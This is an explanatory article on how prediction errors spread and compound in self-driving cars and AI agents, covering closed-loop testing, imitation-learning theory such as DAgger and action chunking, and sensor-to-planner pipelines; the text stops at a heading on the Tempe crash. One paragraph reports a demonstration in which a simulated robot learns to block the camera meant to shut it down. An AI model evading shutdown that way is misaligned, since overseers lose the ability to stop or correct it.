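# How Prediction Errors Spread in Autonomous Vehicles and Advanced AI, and Which Can Be Corrected

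## What prediction errors are and what it means to recover from them

A prediction error is a gap between what a system forecast and what happened, or between the action it chose and one that would have worked. Self-driving cars and AI agents both depend on data-driven prediction. Engineers fit a model to a very large number of examples instead of writing a rule for every case, and the model makes a best guess about situations that more or less resemble those examples. When a guess is wrong, the consequences depend on how the system uses it and whether anything can correct the error in time.

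When a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian at the kerb, its software uses a second or two of camera and radar readings to forecast where she will be in three seconds. A planner then picks a speed and a path that keep clear of that spot. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that its outputs become actions. When a user asks it to repair a program, it reads some files, predicts a useful next command, runs the command, reads the result and predicts again. In both cases, no person checks the prediction before it becomes a movement or a changed file. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes in a guide to testing agents that they alter their surroundings over many turns, "which means mistakes can propagate and compound".

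### Why accuracy on recordings says little about safety

Driving forecasts are usually scored by average displacement error, the mean distance in metres between the predicted and recorded positions. Suppose one forecaster is off by 0.2 metres for 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians and by 4 metres for the one who steps into the road, while another is off by 0.3 metres for all of them. The first has an average error of about 0.20 metres and the second 0.30, so the first scores better even though its 4-metre error could lead to a pedestrian's death.

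A bigger problem than averaging is that a prediction can fit the records and still be a bad thing to act on. The Outline's *When machines go rogue* describes neural networks that researchers trained on pneumonia patients at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. The networks gave better advice overall than hand-designed algorithms, but they would have sent patients with asthma home. The records did show those patients recovering faster, because the hospital put them straight into intensive care. A hospital that acted on the prediction would have removed the care that made it true.

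Engineers therefore distinguish open-loop from closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, they replay a logged drive and compare each forecast with what the pedestrian did. The system's predictions don't change the recording. In a closed-loop test, the system acts on its predictions and its actions affect what happens next, so a car that brakes late is nearer to the pedestrian when it makes its next forecast. Open-loop tests are cheap and repeatable, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover. Real driving is always closed loop, but testing it that way is dangerous, so closed-loop evaluation takes place in simulation, according to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026).

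The horizon is the number of steps over which a system must predict or act. A six-second forecast with a position every half second has a horizon of twelve steps. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports displacement and collisions at each of these twelve steps to show how drift builds up. A repair job that takes an agent two hundred commands has a horizon of two hundred steps.

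Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the system meets in use. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), Missy Cummings, an engineer who advised the US road-safety regulator, gives the example of a fleet that learns one city's buses and then moves to a city with different ones. A system can also cause the shift itself. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which tested learned planners in simulation, observes that a closed-loop drive can lead to a situation that is absent from the training data. For example, a car that has drifted half a metre towards the kerb has a view of the road that few careful drivers have recorded.

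*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven driving systems and found a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error in open-loop tests and driving score in closed-loop tests. A correlation near −1 would mean that systems with smaller errors consistently drove better, but with only seven systems, −0.36 could easily be chance. UniAD had the smallest error, 0.73 metres, and the second-worst driving score, while Hydra-NeXt had the best driving score and an error of 0.92 metres. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) found that a single model's plans were closer to the human driver's path in runs that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 metres away) than in runs it completed (2.0 metres). Part of that gap may arise because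 a crash ends a run before the car has had time to drift from the path, but the figures offer little support for displacement as a measure of safety.

Recordings can still be useful. Wang and colleagues used a score that checks whether the planned path avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes progress. Its rank correlation with closed-loop driving was 0.90 across eight systems. That is a small sample, but the result suggests that the distance measure is a bigger problem than the recordings.

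Agents have a similar problem. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes an open-loop test for agents that operate a phone, in which the model sees a recorded screen, proposes an action, and scores a point if the action matches the recorded one. *GUI-Libra* (2026) gives two reasons to distrust the total score. The test credits only the demonstrated action when several might work, and it samples the screens a demonstrator reached, which may not be the ones the agent would reach. Such a test can also be too harsh, because one failed step on a recording fails the whole task, whereas in live use the agent may be able to notice a wrong tap and go back. *UItron* (2025) offers this as a likely reason for differences between its recorded and live results.

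### Three routes an error can take

Much of the vocabulary for describing errors comes from computer engineering. In 2004, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defined a failure as a departure from correct service, an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of an error. Many errors never cause a failure, because the system overwrites the bad value or never uses it. An error propagates when it passes from one step, component or system to another that relies on its output.

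Compounding error occurs when each mistake makes later mistakes more likely or more serious. For example, a car misjudges a pedestrian's pace, brakes late, and has less road left when it makes its next forecast. Similarly, an AI agent misreads a file name, writes the wrong name in its notes, and relies on those notes forty commands later.

An error can also pass from one component to another. Avižienis and colleagues call a wrong output from component A an external fault for component B, which may itself be working correctly. In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise's explanation, as reported by IEEE Spectrum, was that a model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected correct readings from the lidar, a laser range-finder. The spare sensor therefore did not prevent the crash. For AI agents,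 *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) searched 13,602 documented faults from 40 systems for regular associations between root causes, faults and symptoms. Such associations suggest how errors spread, but the study did not observe the spread directly.

Errors can also spread from one system to many. Copies of a model share its flaws, and connected machines share servers, so several components or copies can fail at once for the same reason, which is called a common-cause failure. IEEE Spectrum mentions a driver trapped among 20 Cruise cars that had all lost their link to the remote-operations centre. The cause was a lost connection rather than a wrong forecast, but the pattern is the same. Stopping when in doubt, which is a nuisance when one car does it, closes a street when twenty do it together. Identical backups do not help against a shared design flaw, so Avižienis and colleagues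 reserve them mainly for hardware that breaks down independently and call for separately designed versions to handle lasting design faults.

### Detectable, correctable, reversible, survivable

Many errors do no lasting damage. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) examined 1,828 runs by teams of language-model agents, mostly built on older models such as GPT-4o, and found at least one local error in 54.3% of the successful runs. Of the errors it could usefully classify by outcome, the agents absorbed or repaired 72.2% and carried the rest forward. A language model assigned the labels, but two human checkers both agreed with 64 of the 73 they reviewed. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that operate graphical interfaces, with a detour or pointless loop in 663 of 1,294 successful runs.

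These were recoverable errors, meaning that some available course of action still avoided serious harm. But "recovery" covers several things that need not go together:

- An error is detectable if a person or a monitor can tell that it is present while there is still time to act. Engineers call an undetected error latent.
- It is correctable in the system if engineers can change the software or data so that it does not recur.
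- It is reversible in the world if some later action can restore what it damaged.
- It is survivable if those who bear the harm come through it and can carry on.

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). Although engineers could correct the fault, the crash was an irreversible failure, meaning one whose harm no later action can undo, whether or not the system can be repaired.

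Phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no visible reason, is nearly the opposite case. It has affected cars from many manufacturers, and by May 2022 the US regulator had received 758 complaints about two Tesla models. Everyone on board notices it, and on an empty road it does no harm. But the cause was still unknown when Cummings wrote about it in 2023, so there was no identified fault to correct.

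Errors can often be reversed only for a limited time. If an agent deletes the wrong records, a backup can restore them only until it expires, and the error can easily go unnoticed for longer than that. Huang and colleagues could restore a saved state from just before an error, replace the faulty step and run the task again. In four of seven set-ups, this rescued clearly more failed runs than a plain rerun, by up to 46.2 percentage points; in the other three it made no clear difference. An autonomous vehicle on the road can't recover this way because there is no saved state of the road to restore.

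Whether an error is survivable depends on whose survival is meant. A plane crash may kill everyone on board while the aviation industry survives and learns from it. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, partly credits the great improvement in air safety to lessons that US investigators drew from each crash. This kind of learning requires survivors who can apply the lessons, and some researchers argue that a failure of advanced AI might leave none.

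### Dhar's map of what to automate

In 2016 Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, proposed a way to decide which decisions to hand to machines. His Decision Automation Map, as the NYU Center for Data Science describes it, plots predictability, from random to a "sure thing", against cost per error. Predictability shows how often errors happen, and cost per error shows how bad they are. Long-term trading is at the random end. Early-education software that gauges a child's level and picks questions to match is a good candidate for automation because its mistakes do little harm. The higher the cost per error, the more predictable a decision must be before it is automated. In the rule's simplest arithmetic form, if p is the chance of an error and c is the cost per error, one automates while p × c stays below what one is prepared to lose, so an error that does a thousand times the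 harm must be a thousand times as rare.

Dhar (2018) put the same two questions to a general audience in *When Should We Trust Machines?*, and his recent book *Thinking with Machines* presents the map as a "trust heatmap" divided by an "automation frontier". Sources differ on where driverless cars belong. The university's early account puts them at the "sure thing" end, given the technology and the physics, with the consequences of an accident as the obstacle. Acronym's *BTS*, a newsletter piece on the book, stresses sensor errors and cars' weaker grasp of their surroundings, though it also quotes Dhar's suggestion that 2025 may come to look like an inflection point. The placement depends largely on what counts as the task, because a pedestrian's next move is less predictable than the physics of steering, which is close to certain.

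The map is a sensible first filter. It fits less well when predictions drive a sequence of actions, because p and c are then not fixed by the task. An early mistake raises the chance of later ones, and the harm from a mistake depends on what happens next. For example, a bad forecast does almost no harm if an alert driver brakes. Theorists of imitation learning quantify this with the recoverability parameter μ, the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert being imitated takes over immediately afterwards. Multiplying p by c also assumes that losses and gains share a scale. The product therefore gives little guidance on the catastrophic failures that Avižienis and colleagues allow for, whose harm is "incommensurably" higher than the benefit of the service. It can also be hard to know p. Dhar himself told The Outline that one can never be entirely sure what a neural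 network has learned, and his *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) attributes much of the difficulty of trusting current AI to this opacity.

### Cummings's lessons from the road

Cummings argues in IEEE Spectrum that the AI in a car and the AI in a chatbot both use statistical reasoning to guess what comes next, whether a word or a steering input, and that neither understands the situation. She draws five lessons, which her workshop slides, *Deploying AI*, extend to "any kind of algorithmic decision maker".

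Her first lesson is that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer. The government report that advocates of driverless cars cite for the claim that drivers cause 94% of accidents describes the driver's error as only the last event in a causal chain. Coding errors come at the start of the chain, where they are latent and harder to deal with. She adds that AI fails in ways that are hard to foresee (phantom braking), that models need constant upkeep as the world changes (the bus), and that designers must think about the whole system around the machine (the stalled cars).

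Her remaining lesson is that probability estimates are no substitute for judgement under uncertainty. She bases it on a Cruise crash in June 2022. The car began a left turn across traffic on a feasible path. Halfway through, it predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn, which was physically impossible at that speed. The car responded in its most cautious way, by braking to a halt, but it was in the middle of the junction, where stopping was dangerous. The Prius drove straight on and hit it, injuring people in both cars.

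The cases are good ones, and their lessons about maintenance and whole systems apply readily to agents. The shared mechanism explains less, because how an error spreads depends at least as much on how fast the system must act and whether it can check its work. A car in a junction has about a second to act, while an agent can usually reread a file or run a test. Huang and colleagues found that agents corrected or worked around about 35% of all their own identified errors, which is hard to reconcile with her 2023 statement that language models cannot assess whether their estimates are good enough.

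Cummings's evidence on safety is mostly a list of incidents, which cannot show how often cars fail per mile. The at least 25 deaths she attributes to automotive AI include deaths involving driver-assistance systems as well as driverless cars. In late 2025 a neurosurgeon argued in the New York Times that driverless cars worked so well that a medical trial with such results would be stopped early. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier (2025) quotes the article and remarks that it reads as if Waymo, the robotaxi company, had paid for it. Even if driverless cars were very safe on average, most of Cummings's lessons would still hold, because they concern the kinds of error that remain.

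The comparison with cars may understate how hard advanced AI is to correct, because an AI system might interfere with the people trying to correct it, which a car cannot do. The Outline describes a demonstration by Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, in which a simulated robot earns a reward for each box it pushes down a chute, and a camera is set to shut it down after the first. The robot can learn to block the camera with boxes so that it can keep pushing others down the chute.

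## How small errors grow when a system acts on its own predictions

The simplest way to build a system that acts is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a model to copy an expert's recorded actions. For driving, engineers record a skilled driver, pair each view of the road with what the driver did, and fit a model to the pairs. The trained model causes its own distribution shift, because its steering partly determines what it sees next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyses how much this shift can increase the system's total error, and much of the later theory either refines that result or proposes ways to avoid the increase.

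### The quadratic bound

A policy is a rule that turns what a system observes into an action. Suppose a cloned policy runs for T steps, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, such as 1 for each step the car spends off course. Let ε be the average chance per step that the policy picks a different action from the expert in the situations the expert encounters. Training data come from the expert's own driving, so ordinary training can measure only this error rate.

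Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in familiar situations and ε still applies. Over T steps, the chance of at least one mistake is therefore at most εT. After a mistake, the policy may be somewhere the expert never went, and ε carries no information about how it behaves there. In the worst case it never finds its way back and pays the full cost of 1 on every remaining step, which comes to at most T. Multiplying the chance by the cost gives the bound:

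expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + εT²

Take ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000. The bound allows an extra cost of 100, but that treats every mistake as if it came at the very start. If the first mistake comes at step t, it spoils only the T − t + 1 steps from there to the end. Averaging over when it happens gives an expected cost of

T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ)/ε ≈ 48

If each mistake adds 5 units of cost before the policy corrects it, the expected cost is 0.5, because the expected number of mistakes is εT = 0.1. That is about a hundredth of the cost without recovery, at the same error rate. Over 2,000 steps, the cost without recovery nearly quadruples, to about 187, while the cost with recovery only doubles, to 1.

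The average of 48 is also far from the result of almost every run. About 90% of runs contain no mistake and add nothing to the total, while the others add around 500 each. A team that ran the policy twenty times would have roughly a one-in-seven chance of seeing no failure.

The T² in the bound cannot be removed in general, because in some problems the total error does grow that fast. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point to such problems in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, including a sequence-prediction task from Kääriäinen. In that task, the model always receives the correct previous output during training but has to rely on its own in use. With the same ε and T, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 47 expected mistakes.

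### A number for recoverability

The whole difference between 48 and 0.5 lies in what happens after a mistake. The recoverability parameter μ measures this. Write Q(s, a) for the expected total cost of taking action a in situation s and then handing control to the expert for the rest of the run. Then

μ = the largest value, over all situations, actions and times, of Q(s, a) − Q(s, the expert's action)

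with negative differences counted as zero. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give this definition in terms of rewards instead of costs, and Ross and colleagues had earlier used essentially the same quantity under the name u. If a car drifts 20 centimetres within a wide lane, a good driver who takes over needs a few steps to bring it back, so the drift adds little. If the car has left a mountain road, the driver can do nothing and the action costs everything that remains of the run. μ is small when the expert can get back, within a few steps, to the sort of situation it would have been in anyway.

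Because μ is a maximum, a single irreversible action pushes it up towards T, even if every other possible mistake is trivial. It also depends on the expert, since a driver who can catch a skid gives a lower μ than one who cannot. μ is a good measure of how hard an error is to correct, but a poor measure of how bad an irreversible failure is, because it counts only the costs within the run. With each step's cost capped at 1, μ can never exceed T, so a wrecked car and a dead pedestrian can receive the same value.

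### DAgger

A low μ does not rescue a cloned policy, because it describes what the expert could do after a mistake, and the cloned policy has rarely seen the expert do it. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to supply the missing examples:

1. The expert performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recording.
2. That policy performs the task itself. In early rounds the expert may take control part of the time, so that a poor policy doesn't spend whole runs stuck in one place.
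3. The expert labels every situation the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. Engineers add these labelled situations to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep whichever policy does best in validation.

To see why this helps, imagine a series of runs in which the learner acts for a while and the expert then takes over. In the first, the expert acts throughout. In the next, the learner acts for one step, then for two, and so on until it acts for all T. Each run differs from the one before by a single extra step of learner control. If the learner does what the expert would have done on that step, the expected cost does not change. If it does something else, the cost rises by at most μ, by definition. Now let ε be the chance of disagreement in the situations *the learner* reaches. Adding up the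 T differences gives

expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + μTε

With μ = 5, ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the extra cost is at most 0.5, as in the example with recovery. If μ is as large as T, the bound returns to εT² and the extra labelling does not improve the guarantee.

DAgger provides a low ε of this second kind. Ross and colleagues proved that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to μT, at least one of the policies has an error rate in the situations it encounters that is close to the lowest any single policy could have achieved on all the collected data. The proof requires a strongly convex loss function. A low error rate also requires a model that can fit the expert across all those situations, since otherwise even the best policy's error rate may be high.

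One test of DAgger used a kart-racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A human expert demonstrated the steering, and a simple linear controller learned from small images of the screen. Plain behaviour cloning did not improve as the expert supplied more laps, because the laps were all alike and did not show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. With SMILe, an earlier method that mixes policies at random, it still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

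In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the Mario trained to copy it had no examples of what to do when standing against one and often got stuck. DAgger's policies learned to get free and covered about 3,000 units of stages whose average length was 4,200 to 4,300 units. The gain was much smaller on a handwriting task, where each guessed letter serves as a clue to the next. DAgger got 85.5% of characters correct, against 83.6% for ordinary training. A wrong letter affects only one small part of the next input, so there is less compounding error to remove.

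The practical drawback is that someone has to let a half-trained policy act, and an expert has to say what it should have done in situations the expert may never have been in. This is easy in a kart game, but on a public road it puts people at risk, and it is hard for a person to give a precise steering angle for a car they aren't steering.

### When behaviour cloning avoids the quadratic growth

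Foster and colleagues showed that learning from recordings alone need not carry a quadratic penalty. For more than a decade, the earlier results had usually been read to mean that it does, and that a live expert removes the penalty. Foster and colleagues studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the expert's action. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The method is already common, and language models learn to predict text this way, though an agent's errors over a long task also depend on its tools and on whether it checks its work.

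Suppose the expert supplies n complete demonstrations, the learner chooses from a finite set of |Π| policies, and R is the largest total reward a run can yield. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's shortfall is at most

8R × log(2|Π|/δ)/n

The formula does not include T, the number of steps, directly. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the maximum total reward R equals T, so the shortfall grows in proportion to T rather than T². If the maximum total is the same for any length of run, as with a single reward for arriving, the shortfall need not grow with T at all.

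The proof counts runs that contain a disagreement instead of counting individual steps. The learner and the expert face the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that a run contains a disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. A run with a disagreement loses at most R. The rest of the proof shows that few runs contain one, because the logarithmic loss fits the probability of the whole demonstration.

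The quadratic bound is still correct for a given ε, but the new result changes how ε relates to the number of demonstrations. The older argument combined two worst cases that cannot happen together under the new result's assumptions. The per-step error is as high as the theory allows only if mistakes cluster in a few runs, while the damage is quadratic only if mistakes are spread out, at about one per run.

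Those assumptions matter. The set of policies must contain the expert's policy, a condition called realisability. The policy must use the same parameters at every step (parameter sharing), as most neural networks do. If it learns a separate rule for each step, the T² growth can return. The expert must also be deterministic, always taking the same action in the same situation. If the expert's actions vary, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as T² even with parameter sharing, and in the worst case a live expert does not help.

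Realisability is the hardest of these assumptions to justify for a car. A human driver turns their head, hears a siren and remembers the junction from yesterday, and a policy that works from cameras may be unable to reproduce the driver's response. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue that a learner that cannot copy the expert everywhere has to interact with its environment to find out which of its unavoidable mistakes are serious. Foster and colleagues leave most of this case to future work, but they note that the extra factor of T returns under one common measure of the mismatch.

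Their experiments varied T directly. They trained imitators on runs of 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and Beamrider, an Atari game, and scaled the rewards so that the expert's average stayed at 1. As the runs got longer, the shortfall hardly changed in Walker2d and fell slightly in Beamrider. It rose a little in a small car-navigation game and clearly in a task where a language model had to close a string of brackets in the right order. They attribute the rise in the bracket task to the expert's policy becoming more complex as the strings get longer, and a measure of the size of the expert network's weights also rose.

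These results fit the theory, but the test conditions favoured it because each imitator had the same architecture as its expert, which guarantees realisability. Squared-error loss also did about as well as logarithmic loss on the walker and the car game, so the experiments provide little evidence that the choice of loss explains the results. They do show that long runs are not necessarily a problem in themselves.

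### Why steering is harder than choosing words

All the results so far count disagreements, which makes sense when the choice is between a few buttons or words. But a steering angle is continuous, so a learned policy will almost never match the expert's angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which a learner can get within about 1/n of the right value after n examples and still count as wrong every time. Then ε is 1 and both bounds are useless. The important question for continuous actions is whether the system shrinks or enlarges small differences.

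When a learner imitates an expert, small errors can grow exponentially even if the system being controlled is stable in the strong sense that the effect of any nudge shrinks to at most C × ρᵗ after t steps, for some C and some ρ below 1. Simchowitz and colleagues proved this for learning methods that return a "simple" policy, meaning one that responds smoothly to the current state, keeps no memory, and adds only noise that does not depend on the state. They constructed a family of tasks in which the system is smooth and is stable both by itself and under the expert's control, and in which a learner can imitate the expert closely on the expert's own runs. For any such method, at least one task in the family makes the error in use grow in proportion to 1.05ᵀ over T steps, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

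A one-dimensional example, adapted from theirs, shows the mechanism. Let x be a car's distance from its intended line, and suppose that each step multiplies x by either 1.1 or −1.1 and then adds the learner's correction. The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which sign applies, because the expert was always exactly on the line. Near the line, any smooth policy's correction is approximately kx for some constant k. Choosing k = −1.1 cancels the error at once if the sign is positive, but multiplies it by −2.2 at every step if the sign is negative. No choice of k shrinks the error in both cases.

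This toy system is unstable, whereas the systems in the theorem would settle down if the learner did nothing. But doing nothing would fail to imitate the expert, and the feedback from any simple policy that fits the demonstrations well destabilises at least one of two systems that look identical in the data.

If the system may be unstable without the expert, errors can grow even faster. On some tasks they grow as 2ᵀ, again up to a ceiling, for every method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations, including methods that produce policies with memory or elaborate randomness. These theorems describe worst cases and do not imply that a typical robot or car behaves this way, but they rule out a general guarantee against such growth. The same paper also proves that plain behaviour cloning keeps the growth modest if the expert's runs are spread widely enough around the states that matter.

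In simulations of the hard stable system, ordinary behaviour cloning got worse in use as training went on, even though its error on held-out expert data kept falling. Random actions did better than every learned policy that chose one action at a time. They caused larger errors at first, but the system's stability kept those errors from building up. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, did better than ordinary cloning, and better still when it generated and carried out four or eight actions at a time.

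### Action chunking and noise injection

In action chunking, a policy observes the state, predicts a short sequence of actions and carries them all out before observing the state again. This can limit the growth of errors, even though more frequent feedback normally improves control. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that if the system is stable without feedback, earlier errors fade during the chunk, and the imperfect policy has fewer chances to react to its own mistakes. They proved that, with chunks above a certain length, the error over a whole run stays within a constant multiple of the error on expert data, however long the run. The proof assumes that the policy would be stable in whatever model of the system it implicitly plans with, but that model need not be accurate.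 The chunks can be short because the required length grows only with the logarithm of constants describing the system.

When the system is not stable by itself, chunking does not provide this protection, and the training data have to change. In noise injection, a machine adds small random disturbances to the expert's actions during the task, but the recording keeps the actions the expert intended. The training data therefore include examples of the expert correcting small deviations. Zhang and colleagues proved that training on an even mix of disturbed and undisturbed runs limits error growth to a factor proportional to T, provided that the expert's control is stable and that the system and policies are smooth. The disturbances push the system furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so those directions get the most examples.

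Unlike DAgger, this method needs only one round of data collection, and the half-trained policy never has to act. The undisturbed runs matter too, because a policy trained only on disturbed runs can learn a slightly wrong version of the normal path.

The experiments support both conditions. In a simulated robot task of hanging up a tool, the team trained policies on 100 expert runs and varied how many predicted actions the robot carried out before taking a new observation. Carrying out slightly more actions at a time raised the success rate sharply. Predicting a long sequence but using only its first action did not help as much, which suggests that the improvement comes from the delayed feedback and not just from learning to predict further ahead. A fast low-level controller made the system stable by tracking the robot's commands, which were target positions for the hand.

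HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, has no such controller, and chunking failed badly on it. Noise injection worked well, matching DAgger and another method that repeatedly gathers data in response to the learner's errors. On a simulated humanoid, noise injection was more reliable than either. Recording the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones ruined performance at high noise levels.

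A car is stable in some respects and not in others. Its suspension damps a bump, but if the car is half a metre to the left of its intended path and the steering stays fixed, the car will not return to that path. For lane keeping, the theory therefore gives more support to recovery examples than to chunking alone.

### Forecasts that feed on themselves

The same arithmetic applies to a model that only forecasts. To predict where a pedestrian will be in three seconds, many models predict a tenth of a second ahead, treat the answer as if it were an observation, and repeat the process 30 times. Let δ be the most that one step can be off when it starts from the true position, and let L be the most by which the model stretches a difference between two starting positions. At each step, the old error grows or shrinks by a factor of at most L, and the model adds up to δ of new error. After k steps,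 the total is at most

δ(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹) = δ(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1)

When L is exactly 1, the sum is simply kδ. With δ = 1 centimetre, the limits are:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 cm | 10 cm | 16 cm |
| 30 | 9.6 cm | 30 cm | 164 cm |
| 60 | 10 cm | 60 cm | 30 m |

At L = 0.9 the error can never exceed 10 centimetres, however far ahead the model predicts, because old errors fade geometrically, as they do in any stable system. At L = 1.1 the first centimetre of error can account for about 16 of the 164 centimetres by step 30. A pedestrian walking along an empty pavement is probably closer to the L = 0.9 case. One who may or may not step off the kerb is closer to L = 1.1, since a small difference in where the model places her could determine whether it predicts that she steps off.

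These figures are upper limits, and real errors often partly cancel. A test of one-step accuracy would still give all three models the same score. Forecasting has an advantage over acting because each new sensor reading replaces the predicted position with a measured one, so the chain of predictions restarts many times a second. The long forecast matters, however, if the car relies on it to commit to a move, such as pulling out in front of traffic.

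DAgger's remedy also applies to multi-step prediction. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a method called Data as Demonstrator, which treats this kind of prediction as a form of imitation. The method runs the model forward on its own predictions and pairs each one with what actually came next in the recording, which takes the place of an expert's labels. Retraining on those pairs teaches the model to bring its forecasts back towards what really happened. Because no person has to label anything, this takes much less human effort than correcting a policy.

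### Training cars on their own mistakes

Driving researchers ran into the shortage of recovery examples early on. *ChauffeurNet* (2018), by Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale of Waymo, reported that 30 million examples of human driving were not enough for plain behaviour cloning to handle complex situations. The researchers took recorded drives, shifted the car away from its real path, and drew a smooth route back. This gave them examples of recovery, which careful drivers seldom provide, without anyone having to drive badly. Some of the altered drives ended in a collision or off the road, so they also added penalties for both. The resulting model drove both a simulated car and a real one.

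The method resembles noise injection, except that the response to each disturbance comes from a curve-fitting procedure rather than an expert. This is probably adequate for a small drift in an empty lane. It is less convincing when the shift would have made another driver brake, because the recorded traffic does not react to it.

Closed-loop training goes further by letting the policy act in a simulator and learn from where it ends up. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2025) applies this idea to models that simulate traffic. At each step, the model picks from its most likely moves the one that stays closest to the recorded path. It therefore trains on situations that its own moves created, but stays close enough to the recording to use it as the expert. A 7-million-parameter model trained this way outperformed a 102-million-parameter model from the same family,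 which suggests that training on its own errors helped more than a large increase in size.

*RAD* (2025) trained a driving policy with reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. The policy could make its mistakes in photorealistic copies of real streets, built from recorded drives. Training also included an imitation term so that the policy still drove like a person. Its collision rate was about a third that of policies trained by imitation alone. The test streets were new to the policy but had been reconstructed in the same way, so a policy that had learned to exploit flaws in the reconstruction could have scored well too.

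## How errors travel from a car's sensors to its driving plan

Errors can also grow within a fraction of a second, on the way from a car's sensors to its brakes. Many driving systems are modular, with separate programs that handle detection, tracking, prediction, planning and control in sequence. Engineers can build and test each program on its own, but a program can use only what the previous one passes on, so an early mistake or omission limits everything after it.

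### What each stage passes on

Detection finds objects in the camera, radar and lidar data. Tracking links detections from successive moments into one path per object. Prediction forecasts where each object will go. Planning then sets the car's path and speed, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

| Interface | What the next stage receives | What it usually does not receive | Errors that can pass through |
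|---|---|---|---|
| Detection to tracking | A box, a class and a confidence score for each object | Raw sensor readings, faint detections, second-choice classes | Missed object, false object, wrong class, wrong position |
| Tracking to prediction | Each object's path so far, speed and heading | The likely size of the errors, other ways to link the detections | Broken track, swapped identities, jitter that looks like movement |
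| Prediction to planning | Likely future paths, often with probabilities | Unlikely paths, doubts about the inputs | Wrong path, missing path, overconfidence |
| Planning to control | One path and speed for the car | Rejected plans and the forecasts behind them | A plan that is unsafe or that the car cannot follow |

If the detector misses a pedestrian, every later calculation leaves that person out, and if it reports one who isn't there, the car can brake unnecessarily. Even a correct detection can be uncertain. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes that the detector's estimates of whether an object is present, what it is and where it is can each be in doubt.

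Tracking adds errors of its own. In an identity switch, the tracker gives one person's label to another, as in an example from *Towards Robust Human Trajectory Prediction in Raw Videos* (2021) where two people meet and separate. A forecaster that relies on a swapped track predicts one person's path from the other's past movements. The same study found that even a slight camera shake can make tracks so noisy that forecasts from consecutive moments are inconsistent. According to *RealTraj* (2024), methods for handling such problems have tended to address one kind of error at a time. *RealTraj* trains a forecaster to handle missed detections, wrong positions and identity switches together.

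Tracks can be wrong, and even perfect ones may improve forecasts only slightly. Trabelsi, Beveridge and Blanchard (2021), in *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared three forecasters on a dataset of 1,118 hours of recorded driving. One received the positions of all objects at each moment, but nothing to link each object's positions over time. The other two also received tracks. With perfect tracks, the better of these two had an average error of 1.33 metres over five seconds, compared with 1.38 metres for the forecaster without tracks. Noisy tracks could make forecasts worse than using no tracks, so Trabelsi and colleagues suggest considering a forecaster without tracking where a noisy tracker is unavoidable.

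The planner then evaluates possible plans against the forecasts. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (2024) describes a planner that scores candidate paths using the forecast, the goal and the lane map, then passes the best one to a controller for refinement. It also describes an objective that gives more weight to staying in the middle of the lane when the forecast is uncertain. This works only if the planner receives the forecast's uncertainty along with the forecast itself.

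### The Tempe crash, second by second

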